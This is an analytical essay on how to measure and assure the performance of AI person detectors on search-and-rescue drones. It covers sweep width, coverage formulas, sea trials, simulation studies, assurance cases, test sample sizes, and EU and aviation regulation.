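Lateral range is the distance between a searcher and an object at the closest point as the searcher passes it. The lateral range curve shows the share of similar objects that searchers notice at each lateral range. For people searching by eye, the curve is usually highest near the searcher's track and falls gradually on both sides.

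Sweep width is the area under this curve. A searcher misses as many objects inside a strip of this width, centred on their track, as they find outside it. A searcher who finds everything within 15 metres on each side, and nothing further away, has a sweep width of 30 metres. So does one who finds half the objects within 30 metres on each side and none beyond, because both find the same number of objects per kilometre travelled.

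The greatest distance at which a sensor has ever detected an object is a poor substitute for sweep width. Robe and Frost point out that no formula links the two, and that early rescue tables based on maximum ranges made searches look more thorough than they were.

### Coverage and the chance of success

Multiplying the sweep width by the length of the track gives the area effectively swept. Dividing that by the size of the search area gives the coverage, C. The usual formula for the probability of detection, the chance that the search finds a person who is in the area, is:

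probability of detection = 1 − exp(−C)

The formula describes a track scattered at random over the area. If the track consists of n short pieces, each piece effectively sweeps a fraction C/n of the area and misses the person with probability 1 − C/n. All n pieces miss with probability (1 − C/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−C) as the pieces get shorter.

| Coverage | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
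| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |

Doubling the coverage from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of detection by 24 percentage points. Doubling it again to 2 adds another 23 points but takes twice as much extra flying.

The search can succeed only if the person is in the search area. If a planner estimates a 70% chance of that and the probability of detection is 63%, the chance of success is 0.70 × 0.63, or 44%.

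Finding nobody at a coverage of 1 also lowers the chance that the person is in the area from 70% to 46%, so it may be time to look elsewhere. But if the planner overrated the detector and the true probability of detection was 39%, the chance is still 59%, and the planner may send the drone away from the right place.

### How field trials measure sweep width

Sweep width can't be determined from a sensor's specifications, so the Coast Guard has measured it in sea trials since 1978. *NSMRL See/Rescue Project Target Detectability Testing, Modeling, and Analysis* (Anderson, Greenbaum and colleagues, 2006) describes a typical trial. The US Navy wanted to know whether a 7.6-metre orange plastic streamer made survivors easier to see from the air.

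On each test day off Maryland, workboats anchored 15 life rafts and mannequins at random positions and recorded those positions. A patrol aircraft then flew parallel legs at 200 knots while its crew searched by eye. The crews flew four different patterns so they could not learn the positions. The team then calculated how closely the aircraft had passed each object on each leg. The table shows the results for mannequins with streamers.

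| Distance from the aircraft's track | Passes | Detections | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–130 m | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 130–240 m | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 240–540 m | 39 | 13 | 33% |
| 540–800 m | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| 800–3,300 m | 238 | 0 | 0% |

The sweep width is about 330 metres, calculated by multiplying each band's width by its share, adding the results and doubling the total to cover both sides. Crews detected mannequins up to 800 metres away, so a planner who assumed they found everyone within that range would use a strip 1,600 metres wide, almost five times the sweep width.

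The low share closest to the track is probably due to the aircraft, in which crew members had to lean into a bulging window to look almost straight down. A drone camera that points straight down has no such gap, although glint may cause one elsewhere in the picture. Crews in this trial also reported that they could hardly see any targets when looking into the sun.

Because the boats log every object's position, a mannequin that nobody could see in the water still counts as a miss, unlike in image benchmarks.

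A trial of this kind is slow and expensive. The 328 passes over mannequins and about 500 over rafts took 11 flights and 58 hours of searching, and the results are still imprecise. The closest band had 3 detections in 20 passes, so the true detection rate there could be anywhere from 4% to 34%. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (Koester, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) reports that in five trials on land, the estimate stabilized after about 100 chances to detect an object, counting separate passes rather than video frames.

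Each new sensor and setting needs its own trial. For night-vision goggles, U.S. Coast Guard researchers ran five experiments in 1989 and 1990 alone, and a Coast Guard report on goggle trials includes tests of 25 search conditions for an effect on detection. In 2013 the Coast Guard placed 20 objects on the ice near Green Bay, Wisconsin, and found larger sweep widths than the over-water values its planners had been using. On land, Koester and colleagues measured sweep widths of 142 metres for a brightly dressed adult in a Virginia forest in winter and 17 metres for a dull-coloured one in dense forest in Washington State.

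### From a detector's recall to a sweep width

If a drone camera points straight down and everyone in the picture has the same chance of being detected, the sweep width is the width of the strip the camera covers multiplied by the recall per encounter. Recall per encounter is the share of people in the strip whom the detector reports at least once as the drone passes over.

With the 24 mm equivalent lens, a drone at 60 metres covers a strip 90 metres wide. If the detector finds 90% of the people it passes, the sweep width is 81 metres. At 120 metres the strip is 180 metres wide, so a detector that finds 45% of the people it passes has the same sweep width and can search as effectively.

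If recall varies across the picture, each part of the strip needs its own recall figure. Suppose that at an altitude of 60 metres the strip is 90 metres wide, and glint fills a third of it, reducing recall there from 90% to 40%. The sweep width is then 60 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.4 = 66 metres, almost a fifth less than the 81 metres without glint.

A drone that flies 10 kilometres of track over one square kilometre, with a sweep width of 81 metres, has a coverage of 0.81. The formula gives a 56% probability of detection. That is pessimistic for a drone with satellite positioning, which does not fly at random. If it flew exact, adjoining strips and the person stayed put, it would pass over 90% of the area once and have a 90% chance of detecting a person there, for an overall probability of 81%. But the flight takes about 17 minutes, and a one-knot current would carry the person more than 500 metres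 in that time, possibly from a strip the drone hasn't searched into one it has. If the planner knows the current and moves the strips with it, the probability should be closer to 81% than to 56%.

Some studies of search routes skip this step. *Evaluating UAV Path Planning Algorithms for Realistic Maritime Search and Rescue Missions* (2024) counts a simulated person as found as soon as the drone is over the same grid square, which amounts to assuming 100% recall.

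### Time spent checking alarms

Multiplying sweep width by speed gives the area effectively swept per hour. For a sweep width of 81 metres and a speed of 10 metres a second, this is 2.9 square kilometres an hour. The figure is right only if the drone never stops, but many plans have it descend for a closer look at each detection.

If the drone descends to 30 metres at 5 metres a second, looks for ten seconds and climbs back at the same speed, a check takes 22 seconds from 60 metres and 46 seconds from 120 metres. The table shows the square kilometres swept per hour of flight, with a recall of 90% at 60 metres and 45% at 120 metres.

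| Checks per hour of searching | From 60 m | From 120 m | Recall needed at 120 m to match 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 45% |
| 60 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 58% |
| 360 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 79% |

The two heights perform equally only when there are no alarms. With 360 checks an hour, a drone at 120 metres would need a recall of 79% to match the lower flight. The required recall is probably even higher, because a strip twice as wide is likely to contain more logs, buoys and whitecaps. An operator who can dismiss most alarms from the image alone would reduce the loss at both heights.

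The same calculation can be used to set the confidence threshold. For example, if a low threshold at 60 metres gives a recall of 90% and 120 checks an hour, and a higher one gives 80% and 20 checks, the drone sweeps 1.7 square kilometres per hour of flight with the low threshold and 2.3 with the higher one. The higher threshold misses twice as many of the people the drone passes, but it gives a better chance of finding someone on a limited battery. The argument Taipalmaa and colleagues make for low thresholds therefore depends on checks taking hardly any flying time.

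### Choosing the altitude

Marques, Escribano Macias and Angeloudis (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue*, propose a way to calculate the best search altitude for a thermal camera that points straight down:

1. They treat the visible part of a person as a target half a metre across and count how many "cycles", or pairs of pixels, fit across it at each altitude.
2. They convert that number into a probability of detection with Johnson's criteria, a rule derived from tests of how well human observers recognised targets on a display. At 0.75 cycles, the probability is 50%.
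3. They divide the area in the picture by the search area. Their example is a square of 1.2 by 1.2 kilometres, based on a simulation of 20 minutes' drift.
4. They multiply the two numbers and choose the altitude with the highest product.

Johnson's rule is usually written as P = rᴱ/(1 + rᴱ), where r is the number of cycles divided by 0.75 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r. As the drone climbs, the area in view grows with the square of the height while P falls, so their product rises to a single peak and then declines.

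With these formulas, the peak comes where one pixel covers about 39 centimetres of sea and P is only 37%, so at the supposedly best altitude the system misses nearly two out of three people in the picture. This happens because the method covers only a single instant. When a drone flies along a track, the length of the picture in the direction of flight only determines how long a person stays in view. If the system either detects the person throughout that time or not at all, the quantity to maximise is the sweep width, which is the strip width multiplied by P. That peaks at about 25 centimetres per pixel, where P is 75% and the drone flies more than a third lower. If each frame gave an independent chance of detection, the longer view from higher up would be worth more.

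The result also depends heavily on the detection rule. Marques and colleagues mention another rule from earlier research, that five by five pixels are enough to detect a person if false positives are not a major concern. For a target half a metre across, this means 10 centimetres per pixel, which corresponds to flying at about a quarter of the height at which the product peaks. Their calculation does not penalise false alarms, and it assumes that a person shows up as a bright spot against water of uniform temperature. The night trial off Croatia suggests that this assumption is optimistic. They did not test the altitude in flight.

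The method would be more useful with a measured detection curve in place of Johnson's rule. The trial off Maryland provides a rough curve for human observers. When the aircraft flew almost directly towards mannequins with streamers, crews detected 12 of 28 from an altitude of 150 metres, 15 of 45 from 230 metres and 2 of 9 from 300 metres. The last group is very small, but detection of life rafts also fell with altitude, and Anderson and colleagues recommended that the Navy stress low altitude when searching for targets that are hard to see. A drone team could run the same test with a detector and also record the time spent on alarms.

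### Why a second pass helps less than the formula predicts

The exponential formula assumes that each stretch of track gives an independent chance of detecting the person. If a detector finds 45% of people on each pass and the passes are independent, two passes find 1 − 0.55², or about 70%.

Whatever hid the person on the first pass may still be there on the second. Suppose half the people in the water are easy to detect, with an 80% chance per pass, and half are hard to detect, with a 10% chance. The first pass finds 45% of them on average, but most of the people it misses are the hard ones, so the second pass finds only 23% of those left.

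| Passes | Independent misses | Half easy, half hard | Same people missed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 45% |
| 3 | 83% | 63% | 45% |

Glint can cause repeated misses, because a person who crosses the picture along its bright edge on one pass will do so again if the drone repeats the leg. So can a dark wetsuit, which is hard to see from any direction. Human lookouts have the same problem. In Ocean News' *Zelim ZOE Intelligent Detection System Named a Game-Changer in SAR Operations*, former Coast Guard officer Matt Mitchell describes a 2009 accident in which aircraft repeatedly flew over four people in flotation devices after their boat capsized, and the crews did not see them. Three of the four died. Mitchell now works for Zelim, which sells the detection system in the article.

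A second pass helps most when it changes the conditions that caused the miss. Shifting the legs sideways by half a strip moves a person from the edge of the picture towards the middle, and flying at right angles to the first pass moves the glint. If a person appears too small or too dark, the drone has to fly lower or use a thermal camera. Repeating the same flight in the same light mostly gives the detector another chance at people it was already likely to detect.

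Planners who treat two passes over an area as independent will also lower the chance that the person is there by too much. With the numbers above, the formula for independent passes gives 30% of people still undetected after the second pass, but the true share is 42%.

### Drone trials at sea

Ivić, Lanča and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-Supported Maritime Search System*, tested a complete search system in Valun Bay, Croatia, in June 2025. They threw four yellow boards, each half a metre square with a one-metre pole, into the sea as targets. Software predicted how the targets would drift, using current measurements from most of the twelve floating beacons. It kept a map of where undetected targets were likely to be and steered one or two drones towards the most likely areas.

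The drones flew at 75 metres and 8 metres a second, and took a photograph covering about 95 by 53 metres every three seconds. For each photograph, the software reduced the probability that the person was in the area it covered to 32% of its previous value, because the detector's recall in earlier tests had been 0.68. A YOLO-family network processed the photographs only after each mission, so the trial did not test live alerts.

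| Mission | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 25 minutes, up to two drones | All four boards detected, each more than once |
| 2 | 10 minutes, until the radio link became unreliable | Four detections |
| 3 | Under 6 minutes, about 3.75 km from the base, one drone | Three of the four boards detected |

A camera fault also caused one drone to capture only about one photograph in ten during part of the trial. The paper mentions the fault under the first mission but also attributes the low number of detections in the second mission to it.

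The third mission allows a rough check of the theory. If the long side of the photograph lay across the track, the sweep width was about 95 × 0.68 = 65 metres. In six minutes a drone flies 2.9 kilometres, which gives a coverage of at most 0.95 for the circle where the team dropped the boards. The probability of detection is then at most 61%. Finding three of the four boards is consistent with this estimate, but finding one or two would be too.

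The recall of 0.68 is uncertain because it comes from a test set of about 52 images, a tenth of a small collection made for the experiment. The software also applied it to every photograph as if each gave an independent chance of detecting the board. At that speed, most points in the strip appear in two successive photographs, so a single pass cut the probability there to about 10% of its earlier value. If the detector had missed the board in both photographs for the same reason, the correct figure would have been 32%, and the software would have steered the drones away from that water too soon.

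The boards carried no satellite trackers, so the team could only estimate where they were. As a result, nobody knows how often a drone flew over a board without detecting it, and a sweep width can't be calculated without that count. Ivić and colleagues also don't report false detections. The trial shows that drift prediction, route planning and image analysis can work together at sea, but not how well the detector would find a swimmer, who is harder to see than a yellow board.

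A second trial used a target closer to a real casualty. In *A^SAR* (2025), researchers dropped a mannequin into Lake Ontario in September 2025, let it drift for an hour, then sent a fixed-wing drone along a route calculated to find it as early as possible on average. The drone found the mannequin in 150 seconds, within 20% of the predicted time. The paper gives the sweep width of the drone's downward-facing cameras as 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres). One find is encouraging but can't confirm that figure, because a sensor with half the sweep width might also have found a single mannequin on a well-chosen route.

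Trials with real people are harder to organise. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) describes a drone search on land for 78 volunteers. Fog and wind spoiled some of the images, so the team could not identify individual people in them. They therefore could not tell when the drones first detected each volunteer, which they needed to know to compare the search's actual progress with the predicted progress. Numbered caps would help identify people in a sea trial.

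### Simulated searches with weak detectors

In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (August 2026), Angelis and Boukas tested how much detector quality matters when a drone searches for someone who has fallen from a ship. They ran more than a million simulated searches. The drone took off from the ship 5 to 20 minutes after the fall, flew at 20 metres a second and had a 30-minute battery. It followed one of five patterns over an area that grew as the person drifted. The detector had a 30%, 50% or 100% chance of finding a person in a frame.

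| Pattern | 30% detector | 50% detector | 100% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag from one edge | 52% | 59% | 61% |
| Parallel lines | 49% | 55% | 56% |
| Spiral from the centre | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Most probable spot first | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| Most probable spot first, with efficient routes | 80% | 82% | 83% |

The figures are the average share of people found. The search pattern affected this share much more than the detector did. Starting at the centre, where the person is most likely to be, found far more people than working in from one edge. With the best pattern, replacing a perfect detector with one that misses 70% of the time lowered the share found by only two percentage points and raised the time needed to find half the people from 195 to 230 seconds. Wind had a larger effect. The same pattern found 97% of people in a wind of 5 metres a second and 65% at 25.

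The tolerance for weak detectors comes largely from the assumption that the 30% chance of detection applies to each frame. The simulated camera takes 30 frames a second, and from 60 metres the person is in view for about 2.5 seconds, or 75 frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 75 would be far below one in a billion. In the tables, the weak detector still does somewhat worse than the perfect one, probably because many simulated people were in view for only a few frames, but its chance of detecting a person per encounter is far higher than 30%.

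A real detector might instead miss the same people in every frame. If it missed 70% of people this way, no flight pattern could find more than 30%, compared with the 80% in the table. The study therefore shows that a good pattern makes up for random misses from frame to frame, but not how well a pattern works when the detector always misses some people.

Angelis and Boukas also assume that the detector never raises a false alarm, so the simulated drone never stops to check one. They report in the abstract that the success rate is above 80% even when the search starts 20 minutes after the fall. Their tables average over starts between 5 and 20 minutes and don't separate out the latest starts, for which the search area is largest and the results are presumably worse.

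### What the US Coast Guard has done

The U.S. Coast Guard plans searches with software that simulates thousands of possible drift paths. The software needs a sweep width, or the curve behind it, for every sensor. *Evaluating Search Effectiveness*, a set of Coast Guard slides from 2023, lists three obstacles: the traditional trials are "exceptionally resource intensive", people do not use sweep width consistently when they describe sensors, and there was no adequate method to evaluate AI detection for search planning, though research on one had begun.

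Mitchell, who used to oversee the service's planning systems, gives a similar account from the other side of the market. He says planners could reliably include three of the about 20 types of sensor in use.

The Coast Guard had already started looking for partners in November 2022, when it offered in a notice (*Coast Guard November 2, 2022*) to supply companies with video from its sensors and develop evaluation methods with them. One agreement, with Zelim, was meant to produce an objective way to compare AI detection with accepted standards in various conditions, according to Ocean News' *Zelim Teams Up with US Coast Guard to Trial AI*. In June 2024, the Coast Guard announced that it intended to sign another agreement with the drone maker AeroVironment (U.S. Coast Guard, 2024).

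The sources used here report praise from these partnerships but no sweep width. Mitchell says the Coast Guard's feedback on Zelim's system was "overwhelmingly positive" and that the system tells people apart from seabirds, buoys and reflections on the water. The article gives no detection rate, number of false alarms or test conditions to support these claims.

Figures for area searched need the same caution. Brent Bergan, who joined the detection company Sentient after a career in the Coast Guard, writes that a helicopter can search 9 square miles an hour in the usual way and 180 with the company's ViDAR system. At 100 miles an hour, 180 square miles an hour means a strip 1.8 miles wide. The sweep width would be that large only if the system detected everyone in the strip. At a recall of 20%, it would be about a third of a mile, still several times the width implied by the figure of 9 square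 miles an hour. Until somebody measures the recall in a trial like the one off Maryland, the figure of 180 is a vendor's claim about how much water its camera views.

The U.S. Coast Guard is preparing new trials. In June it posted a request to industry, *Marine Vessel Support Services for Search and Rescue (SAR) Field Exercises* (2026), for boats to support a series of experiments between September 2026 and October 2027. The experiments are part of a project to improve sensor performance models for search and rescue, which the Coast Guard says covers the electro-optical and infrared cameras on its aircraft and vessels. The description does not make clear whether the trials will also measure software that looks for people in the images, and a sweep width for a crew member watching a screen would not apply to such software.

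In April 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Coast Guard was already seeking contractors to supply drone services that would detect and classify targets at sea, including people in the water who need rescue. If it begins using such a service before the trials end in late 2027, its planners may have no measured sweep width for estimating how thoroughly the drones have searched an area.

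## What it would take to justify relying on a detector in a rescue

The evidence a rescue service needs depends on how it uses the detector's output. A mediocre detector can help an operator who watches the whole video and treats the detections as hints. But if a planner rules out an area because the same detector reported nobody there, the search may move away from the missing person.

### Prompt, filter or search record

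A detector acts as a prompt when the operator watches the live video and the software draws boxes on it. It acts as a filter when the operator sees only the images the software picks out, as in the search for the hiker in Japan. It supports a search record when the planner uses the detector's performance to calculate how thoroughly the drone has searched an area.

| Use | What happens to a person the detector misses | What the service needs to show |
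|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The operator may still see them in the video | Operators find more people with the boxes than without |
| Filter | Nobody sees them on this pass | The detector finds at least as many people as an operator who watches everything |
| Search record | Nobody sees them, and the planner lowers the estimated chance that they are there | The recall per encounter in the conditions of the flight |

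Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's approach to AI tools in aviation (EASA, 2026), a tool may need no formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. An operator who only dismisses a search detector's false boxes has not fully verified its output, because the water without boxes, where the detector may have missed someone, goes unchecked.

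A detector meant as a prompt can become a filter, because operators who trust its boxes may stop looking elsewhere. EASA warns that people may trust AI output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A rescue service can check for this during exercises by counting how many of the people the detector misses are still found by the operator. If the operator finds almost none of them, the detector is working as a filter and needs the evidence required for one.

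Misses do the most damage in a search record because a planner who overrates the detector sends the drone away from the right place. Suppose a planner gives one area a 70% chance of containing the person and three other areas 10% each. The drone searches the first area and the detector reports nobody. If the planner believes the flight had a 90% chance of finding a person there, the area's chance falls to 19% and each of the others rises to 27%, so the next three flights go to the other areas. But if the flight had only a 50% chance of finding the person, the first area still has a 54% chance of containing them, and the others have 15% each. At 17 minutes a flight, the drone stays away from the most likely area for 51 minutes.

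### An assurance case for one drone

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* cites earlier work that made such an argument (2026) for software that detects pedestrians at crossings. The example here is a hypothetical rescue station that wants to use a detector for its search record.

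The station's drone flies at 60 metres and 10 metres a second. With a 24 mm equivalent lens pointing straight down, it covers a strip 90 metres wide and keeps a person in view for about five seconds. The detector examines two frames a second at full resolution, so it gets about ten frames of each person. Software alerts the operator when the detector reports something at the same spot on the water in at least three of those frames.

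The station limits its claims to these operating conditions:

- an altitude of 50 to 70 metres above the water, measured with a laser altimeter
- a camera pitch between −90 and −70 degrees, facing away from the sun
- daylight, with the sun between 15 and 50 degrees high
- wind of up to 8 metres a second
- adults in the water with their heads above the surface, in any clothing
- one stretch of coast, from April to October
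- the same camera, software version and confidence threshold as in the tests

Within these conditions it makes three claims:

1. The detector triggers an alert in at least 95% of encounters.
2. It triggers no more than 60 false alerts per hour of searching.
3. The alert reaches the operator's screen within ten seconds of the person entering the picture.

Supporting the first claim requires passes over people or dummies at known positions, none of which appeared in the training images. Benchmark recall cannot replace these passes. If misses were independent between frames, a recall of 51% per frame would be enough for the three-frame rule to produce an alert in 95% of encounters. Because misses cluster, the recall needed could be much higher, and it can be determined only from whole passes.

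To justify the second claim, the station needs many hours of testing over water it knows to be empty. Checking 60 alerts an hour at five seconds each would take about five minutes of every hour. Ten hours at that rate would produce 600 alerts, enough to make chance variation in the total small, but changes in conditions cause much more variation. In the mountain tests by Venkat and Anjali, the false alarm rate at new locations was up to 3.4 times the target. Testing on many separate days therefore matters more than testing for many hours. If the rate stays below 60 on 14 randomly chosen days, the station can be 95% confident that it would exceed the limit on fewer than one day in five. That is weak assurance, but the crew would at least notice a flood of false alerts and could stop using the detector for the day.

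The third claim does not need a separate trial, because the same passes support both claims if the station counts a pass as successful only when the alert arrives within ten seconds. The measurement should include the radio link at full range and the time an alert waits while the operator handles another. The drone flies 100 metres in ten seconds, so the alert must also include the position where the system detected the person.

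The next step is to look for reasons why the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives the example of a small drone whose assurance case claims that it reliably identifies nearby airborne hazards because its several sensors back each other up. The paper shows how badly calibrated sensors can make the same error together, so that combining them makes matters worse. The rescue station would have the same problem if it assumed that a thermal camera catches whatever the ordinary camera misses, because a person in a cold, dark wetsuit may be invisible to both. Other possible flaws are test dummies that are easier to see than people, safety boats that the detector has learned to associate with swimmers, and a threshold that somebody changed after the tests.

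Outside its operating conditions, the detector can keep running as a prompt, but the planner does not count the area as searched by it. Software can check the altitude, camera pitch and sun position continuously and mark on the map which strips count. If the drone climbs to 100 metres for two minutes to cross a headland, the software records the 1.2 kilometres it flies in that time as not searched by the detector. The software cannot check who is missing, so the search coordinator has to decide that the claim does not apply if the casualty is a child or may be floating face down with little of the head showing. A software update also takes the detector outside its operating conditions until the station repeats the tests.

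### How many encounters are enough

A detector that misses 5% of people has a 0.95ⁿ chance of missing no one in n independent encounters. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.85%. So 59 independent encounters without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%.

That result, like the conformal guarantee, holds only for the mixture of conditions in the trial. A service that wants the same assurance for each combination of three altitude bands and three levels of glare needs 9 × 59 = 531 encounters.

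Even a very good detector would probably fail this test. With a true miss rate of 1%, it has a 55% chance of no misses in 59 encounters, but only a 0.5% chance of no misses in all 531. The service can plan a larger trial that allows for a few misses.

| Misses allowed in each combination | Encounters in each combination | Total for nine | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate passes all nine |
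|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 531 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 93 | 837 | 9% |
| 2 | 124 | 1,116 | 29% |
| 3 | 153 | 1,377 | 53% |

The service has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it begins with 59 encounters and adds more each time the detector misses someone, it gives a bad detector several chances to pass, and the confidence is no longer 95%.

The easiest way to reduce the number of encounters needed is to narrow the operating conditions. The station in the example flies in only one altitude band, which cuts the number from 531 to 177. If turning the camera away from the sun also removes the strongest level of glare, 118 are enough. Testing only the hardest combination of conditions is difficult because it is not obvious which one that is. A person seen from 120 metres covers few pixels, but a drone flying at 30 metres and 10 metres a second keeps them in view for only 2.5 seconds, which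 may be too short for the alert rule.

A service could also settle for a lower recall, as long as the search record states it accurately. If a detector finds 80 people in 100 independent encounters, its true recall is probably between 71% and 87%. For a strip 90 metres wide, that gives a sweep width of 64 to 78 metres, which is precise enough to plan with.

All of these numbers assume independent encounters, which is the requirement published test sets are furthest from meeting. Fifty-nine frames of one swimmer amount to roughly one encounter, and all of MOBDrone's footage shows the same two divers. If misses depended only on who was in the water, finding both divers every time would show only that a detector's miss rate is below 78%.

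Repeated passes over the same person give more evidence than repeated frames, but less than passes over new people. A standard approximation for the number of independent encounters is n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of passes, m the number of passes per person and r the correlation between passes over the same person. Suppose ten volunteers each receive six passes, and r is 0.3. The 60 passes then count as 60/2.5 = 24 independent ones. If the detector missed none of them, the test would show a miss rate below about 12%, compared with 5% for 60 independent passes. Changing the heading, the volunteers' clothing and their position in the image between passes would lower r.

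Trials of human searchers include differences between searchers, which repeated trials of a single detector lack. In 2002, Robe and Frost sent 32 people along a 2.25-kilometre track in a West Virginia wood where 12 orange gloves and 9 black rubbish bags lay at random positions. This gave 32 × 12 = 384 chances to detect a glove and 288 to detect a bag, spread across people with different eyesight and habits. Flying one detector past 12 dummies 32 times would also give 384 encounters, but they would differ only in the dummies, the water and the light.

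### Dummies, volunteers and simulation

Dummies can provide most of the encounters. They can float in cold or rough water for hours, and a satellite tracker can log where they are. At the rate of the trial off Maryland, 531 encounters would take about 37 hours of searching. But a dummy doesn't swim, splash or wave, and without a heater it has no warm face for a thermal camera to detect. An anchored dummy also rides the waves differently from a drifting body. Any of these differences could make a dummy easier or harder to detect than a person.

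Volunteers make realistic targets, but they only take part in mild conditions. They can't safely spend an hour in a winter sea or float unconscious. Safety rules also keep boats near them, as in SeaDronesSee, so a detector may learn to associate swimmers with nearby boats. That association doesn't hold for a person who has fallen from a ship at night and has no boat nearby.

Tests with volunteers and tests with dummies work best in combination. On a calm day, a team can put both in the water together and fly the same passes over them. If the detector finds both equally often, this supports using dummies in weather too dangerous for volunteers. The support is partial, since waves may hide a limp dummy more or less than a swimmer. If recall differs, the team can correct the dummy results or build a better dummy.

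Researchers can use simulation to study drift and search patterns, but not to measure a detector's recall if they set that recall themselves. In their simulated searches, Angelis and Boukas gave the detector the same chance of finding a person in a frame at 60, 90 and 120 metres, although a real person would cover a quarter as many pixels from 120 metres as from 60. Running the simulation more than a million times did not make that assumption any less uncertain.

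Simulators that render images test the detector itself and are good at exposing its failures. If a detector misses a rendered swimmer in a dark coat, its developers know what to film next. Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because real glitter and foam are hard to render. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a case study of a fire-fighting drone whose developers used simulation and automatically generated tests. Assuring its machine-learned sensing and getting approval to operate it were still open problems.

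### What existing frameworks ask for

EASA comes closest to asking for the evidence described above. Its conference paper recommends that aviation authorities ask what a system is for, what its limits are, how well its data represent those limits, and whether tests covered abnormal and rare conditions. It also recommends asking whether the expected human role is realistic and how the operator would notice if performance got worse after deployment. The paper does not set a pass mark for any particular task.

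These expectations are not yet rules. EASA published its first proposal for AI in November 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a third issue of its concept paper, which extends its guidance to systems that work with little or no human supervision.

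None of this seems likely to apply to a search detector. In EASA's list of examples of AI in aviation, the one for drones is spotting objects on a delivery pad, where a failure could lead the drone to land on something. A search detector's failure doesn't make the flight less safe. The EU's basic aviation regulation also excludes aircraft on search and rescue flights that a member state controls, unless the state chooses to apply it.

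The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft and ground systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026, with a companion document on use cases due in mid-2027. The group's remit includes AI "for use with" aircraft systems, which is broad enough to cover a search detector. But the standard is meant to support certification, so it would apply to a detector that needs no certificate only if a buyer asked for that.

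AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, fits a search detector better because it applies whether or not the component flies the aircraft. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes it as a process with ready-made argument patterns that developers can fill with evidence. It is published and free to use, but it is voluntary, and the developer has to supply the numbers. For the station in the example, the requirement would be 95% recall per encounter, and the 59 encounters would belong to the testing stage.

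The planning method in the International Aeronautical and Maritime Search and Rescue Manual (IAMSAR), which two United Nations agencies publish jointly, uses a sweep width for every sensor. The U.S. Coast Guard describes sweep width as the international standard and says planners need each sensor's performance over its whole range, for every combination of search object and environmental condition. For a detector, that means many more than nine combinations. A service that wants both an argument about how its detector was built and a sweep width for its planners would have to use AMLAS and the IAMSAR method together.

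### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its main safety requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission, a system can fall into that class if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a component that keeps such a product safe, or if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The first condition probably leaves out a detector that has no part in flying the drone.

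One listed high-risk use is detecting people for migration or border control. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples in which a system that detects people in distress at sea is not high-risk if it is used only for search and rescue, but maritime surveillance that leads a patrol to intercept or board a vessel is high-risk. The same software on the same drone can therefore be high-risk or not, depending on who receives the alerts. Many coastguards do both jobs, so they would need to keep the alerts separate or meet the high-risk requirements.

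Another entry on the list covers software that dispatches emergency services or decides who gets help first. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a wildfire system that triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to send them. By analogy, software that launched a lifeboat whenever the detector reported a person, or that ranked several swimmers for pick-up, might be high-risk. Software that only drew a box on an operator's screen probably would not be. Having a person approve each launch would not be enough to change the classification, according to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

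The high-risk requirements also won't apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that an amendment extended the deadlines when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act will probably never require proof of recall for a detector that only finds people in distress. A rescue service that wants such proof has to require it in the purchase contract.

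### Whether demanding proof costs lives

Strict proof takes time, and people may die while a useful detector is kept out of service. Suppose a service makes 100 searches a year and finds the person in 50 of them. If a detector would raise that to 60, a year spent on trials would leave ten more people unfound. The standard may also be far higher than the one people meet. In the trial off Maryland, aircrews looking out of the windows detected no more than a third of the mannequins in any distance band. A detector that found 60% in the same conditions would be much better than those crews but would fail a 95% requirement.

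This argument assumes that the detector performs better than the unaided eye. If its boxes made operators less attentive, or if false alerts took up their time, the same service might find 40 people instead of 50. Without a measurement, nobody knows whether waiting would lose ten lives or save them. The most closely related results, from the image search for people carrying weapons and the search for the hiker in Japan, are not reassuring enough to settle the question.

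Comparing operators with and without the detector takes fewer resources than strict proof. A team films passes over dummies and volunteers at known positions and mixes this footage with long stretches of empty sea. One group of operators watches with the detector and another without, and the groups swap for the second half. This is the relevant comparison because the service would use the detector with operators, not on its own.

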